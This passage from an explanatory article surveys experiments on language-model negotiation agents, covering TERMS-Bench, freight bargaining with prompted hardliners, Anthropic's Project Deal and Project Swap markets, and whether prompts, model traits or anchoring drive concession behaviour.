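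Overreaching did more harm in the auction because nobody could concede afterwards. If a buyer who values an item at 100 bids 70, and a seller whose cost is 60 asks for 90, they don't trade and lose a possible joint gain of 40. With full disclosure, every model asked for more above its cost as a seller, and nearly every model bid further below its value as a buyer. Agents who could have traded profitably were still matched with each other, but in many of these pairs the bid was now lower than the asking price.

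The third setting was ordinary bargaining between one buyer and one seller. Any deal in this setting realises the whole surplus, so disclosure can affect only how often the agents agree and how they divide the surplus. With a limit of six messages, Grok 4.7 reached agreement in 80% of negotiations when the agents knew only whether a profitable deal existed, and in all of them under full disclosure. But the division became very lopsided under full disclosure, with Grok's sellers getting 98.7% of the surplus when they went first and 17.4% when the buyer did.

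Erdogan and colleagues count this as a worse outcome because their score rewards balance. It is also close to what game theory predicts. The sixth message could only be an acceptance or a rejection, so the agent that opened also made the last offer, and neither agent lost anything by waiting. The agent making the last offer can then take the whole surplus, as in the fixed-round procedures that Osborne and Rubinstein describe. Most of the other models divided the surplus more evenly.

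Demands sometimes rose. Under full disclosure, GPT-5.1 made the last possible offer in 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations, and in 13 of those it asked for a larger share than in its previous proposal. Raising the demand makes sense when the opponent can only accept or get nothing, but none of the concession curves in earlier sections allows for it.

In a different test, models did use exact information about their opponent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, in which 13 models bargained over a price with a program whose reservation value, urgency and bargaining stance they couldn't see. Because the researchers wrote the program, they could calculate a near-optimal way to bargain with it. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 the hidden traits closed the whole gap between its usual payoff and the near-optimal payoff, while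 giving it the correct probabilities for those traits closed only 1%. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, remained far below the near-optimal payoff even when it was told the traits.

### Hardliners that accept

A company might try to get a better price by instructing its agent to be stubborn. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, tested how well models play such roles. In simulated talks of up to ten rounds, a broker tried to hire a lorry at a low rate and the carrier held out for a high one. The broker used a formula based on the time-dependent curves of Faratin and colleagues. The carrier was either a program with a fixed strategy or GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, prompted to play the same character.

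| Carrier's character | Deals with the programmed carrier | Deals with the prompted carrier |
|---|---|---|
| cooperative | 100% | 99.7% |
| copies the broker's concessions | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| holds out until shortly before the deadline | 100% | 71.6% |
| opens very high and, after one large drop, barely moves | 24.4% | 63.0% |
| hardliner | 4.4% | 52.9% |

The programmed hardliner rarely made a deal, because it left if the broker had not come at least 60% of the way from the lowest rate to the highest by round 8, and the broker's target usually started only halfway up. The program's few deals were, on average, 59% of the way up. The prompted hardliners settled at 34%, and their deals also came in round 8 on average. Many of them seem to have accepted an offer at the point where the program would have left.

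The prompted and programmed carriers were not exactly equivalent, because the prompts set their own limits on how much a carrier could concede per round, and these may not have matched the programmed curves. The prompted carriers that held out until the deadline were also harder to deal with than the programmed ones, so a prompt doesn't always produce a softer negotiator. Still, the hardliner result matters for Abreu and Gul's theory of reputation, because a broker has much less reason to give in if it expects a prompted hardliner to settle about half the time.

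Nguyen and colleagues also let GPT-OSS 20B set the broker's offers itself, against the programmed carriers. The model reached a deal in 70% of negotiations and the formula in 64%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the model paid higher rates. It also replaced an offer with one that was worse for the carrier an average of 2.6 times per negotiation. The broker's target changed only once in each negotiation, which can't explain so many reversals. The model was advised in its prompt to concede gradually, but it was not told to avoid going back on its concessions. The monotonic concession protocol would have forbidden these reversals.

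### Which model comes out ahead

Against the program in TERMS-Bench, every model faced the same 1,800 negotiations. A deal was possible in 1,200 of them:

| Negotiator | Share of the surplus | Possible deals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 99% |
| GLM-5.1 | 69% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 99% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52% | 99.9% |
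| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 52% |
| program conceding 30% of the remaining distance per offer | 39% | 99.9% |
| program conceding 1% of the remaining distance per offer | 27% | 92% |

Nearly all the models reached nearly all the possible deals, so the agreement rate is a poor measure of skill. ByteDance's Doubao had the highest agreement rate of the models but got much less from its deals than Claude Opus 4.6. Conceding slowly wasn't enough to do well either. The two simple programs at the bottom of the table differed only in how fast they conceded, and the slower one got less.

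All 13 models did worse when the opponent's messages contained real clues to its stance, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them react badly. This weakness might help explain a finding from a large competition between AI negotiators that Vaccaro and colleagues ran in 2025. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often and created more value.

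Project Deal tested the value of a better model in a market with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them without further human input. The company ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest Claude model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in the one copy whose deals participants carried out.

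In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent made about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are substantial amounts given the median price of $12. In another copy of the market, the folding bike sold for only $38 when Haiku was the seller. Yet the participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other preferred their results with Haiku.

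Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed with a more controlled market, where employees in six offices exchanged books through Claude agents. Anthropic reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected the outcome more than the instructions did. The markets fell short mainly because agents knew too little about what their owners liked to read. Yale has since analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), but its announcement did not name the models or the winner.

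### Trait, prompt or anchor?

An agent may keep asking for about the same amount because its model tends to do so, because the prompt suggested the figure, or because the agent took the figure from the other side's offers.

The best evidence that a model's concession style is stable comes from TERMS-Bench. Some models opened high and held firm, some opened high and then conceded, and others accepted early. Zhang and colleagues varied the opposing program's behaviour in six ways, for example by making it aggressive or its prices erratic. This changed a model's behaviour much less than switching to another model did, and no model moved from one style to another. The ranking of the models also stayed nearly the same when prices from Amazon's catalogue replaced invented ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across 11 models. But all the models received the same instructions, so the results don't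 show whether a model's style would stay the same under a different prompt.

In several other experiments, the prompt could explain much of the behaviour. When Shah and colleagues varied the strength of the two sides, the buyer's prompt named $225,000 as its target price. A buyer that kept offering $225,000 may have been following its instructions rather than failing to see that it could afford more. GPT-4.1-nano's median price also rose from $228,500 in the original negotiation to $235,000 in most of the rewritten versions, although neither side's limit had changed.

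Prompts can also determine when agents concede. Cosentino and colleagues instructed their agents to start converging on a deal from turn 16 and, from turn 31, to accept anything better than their reservation value, which the researchers had set at the worst feasible contract. A sudden late concession in this experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the model would pace its concessions without such a schedule.

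This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the instructions mattered less than the model. But many of the instructions in Project Deal concerned style, such as whether to be friendly or bargain hard. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also stated asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic controlled for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on what sellers got. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. A number in the instructions may therefore matter more than an order to be tough, although people who named higher prices may have had better things to sell.

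The other side's influence is harder to isolate. The first price in the car negotiations predicted the last, but both agents ran on the same model with similar prompts, so a shared tendency could have produced both the opening price and the response to it. A programmed opponent would avoid this problem. Researchers could vary its opening price separately from the target in the model's prompt, and repeat the test with several models. If an agent's later demands followed the opponent's opening price while its own target stayed the same, that would be clear evidence of anchoring.

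Even this test would measure demands, not aspirations. Researchers could ask the model before each offer what price it would consider good enough, as Selten's software did with people, but asking might change how it bargains. The evidence so far fits a mixed explanation, in which models seem to take many of their figures from the prompt and the early offers but differ in how well they defend those figures.

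### From one deal to the next

Most of the experiments with language models measure how the models concede within a single negotiation. They do not measure how the models adapt from one negotiation to the next, because each negotiation begins with a fresh prompt and no record of earlier deals.

Some models do adapt across negotiations. In 2023, Fu and colleagues had models repeat a buyer–seller game and receive feedback from another AI model between rounds. Cosentino and colleagues report that some of the models improved their final prices this way. But these models were coached, so they didn't necessarily raise or lower their aspirations because of their last payoff. Cosentino and colleagues also mention a 2024 study by Liao and colleagues, in which self-play substantially improved models' performance in games that resemble negotiation.

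In one version of TERMS-Bench, an agent acts as a merchant making a series of deals, and carries its cash and its beliefs about each supplier from one deal to the next. The agent also pays operating costs, so negotiating badly can bankrupt it. The five strongest models survived every session and finished with $380 to $443 on average. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one session out of four and GPT-4o-mini in half of its sessions. These figures show how small mistakes add up over several deals, but not whether a model opened higher after a good deal or lower after a bad one.

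To test directly whether a model adapts its aspiration, researchers could have it sell the same item repeatedly, with a record of its past deals in the prompt, and ask it before each sale what price would be good enough. If earning $100 more in one deal raises that price by $10 for the next, the model's aspiration persistence λ is 0.9. If the price always stays at the target given in the prompt, λ is 1 and the model isn't adapting its aspiration, even if it concedes readily within each negotiation.
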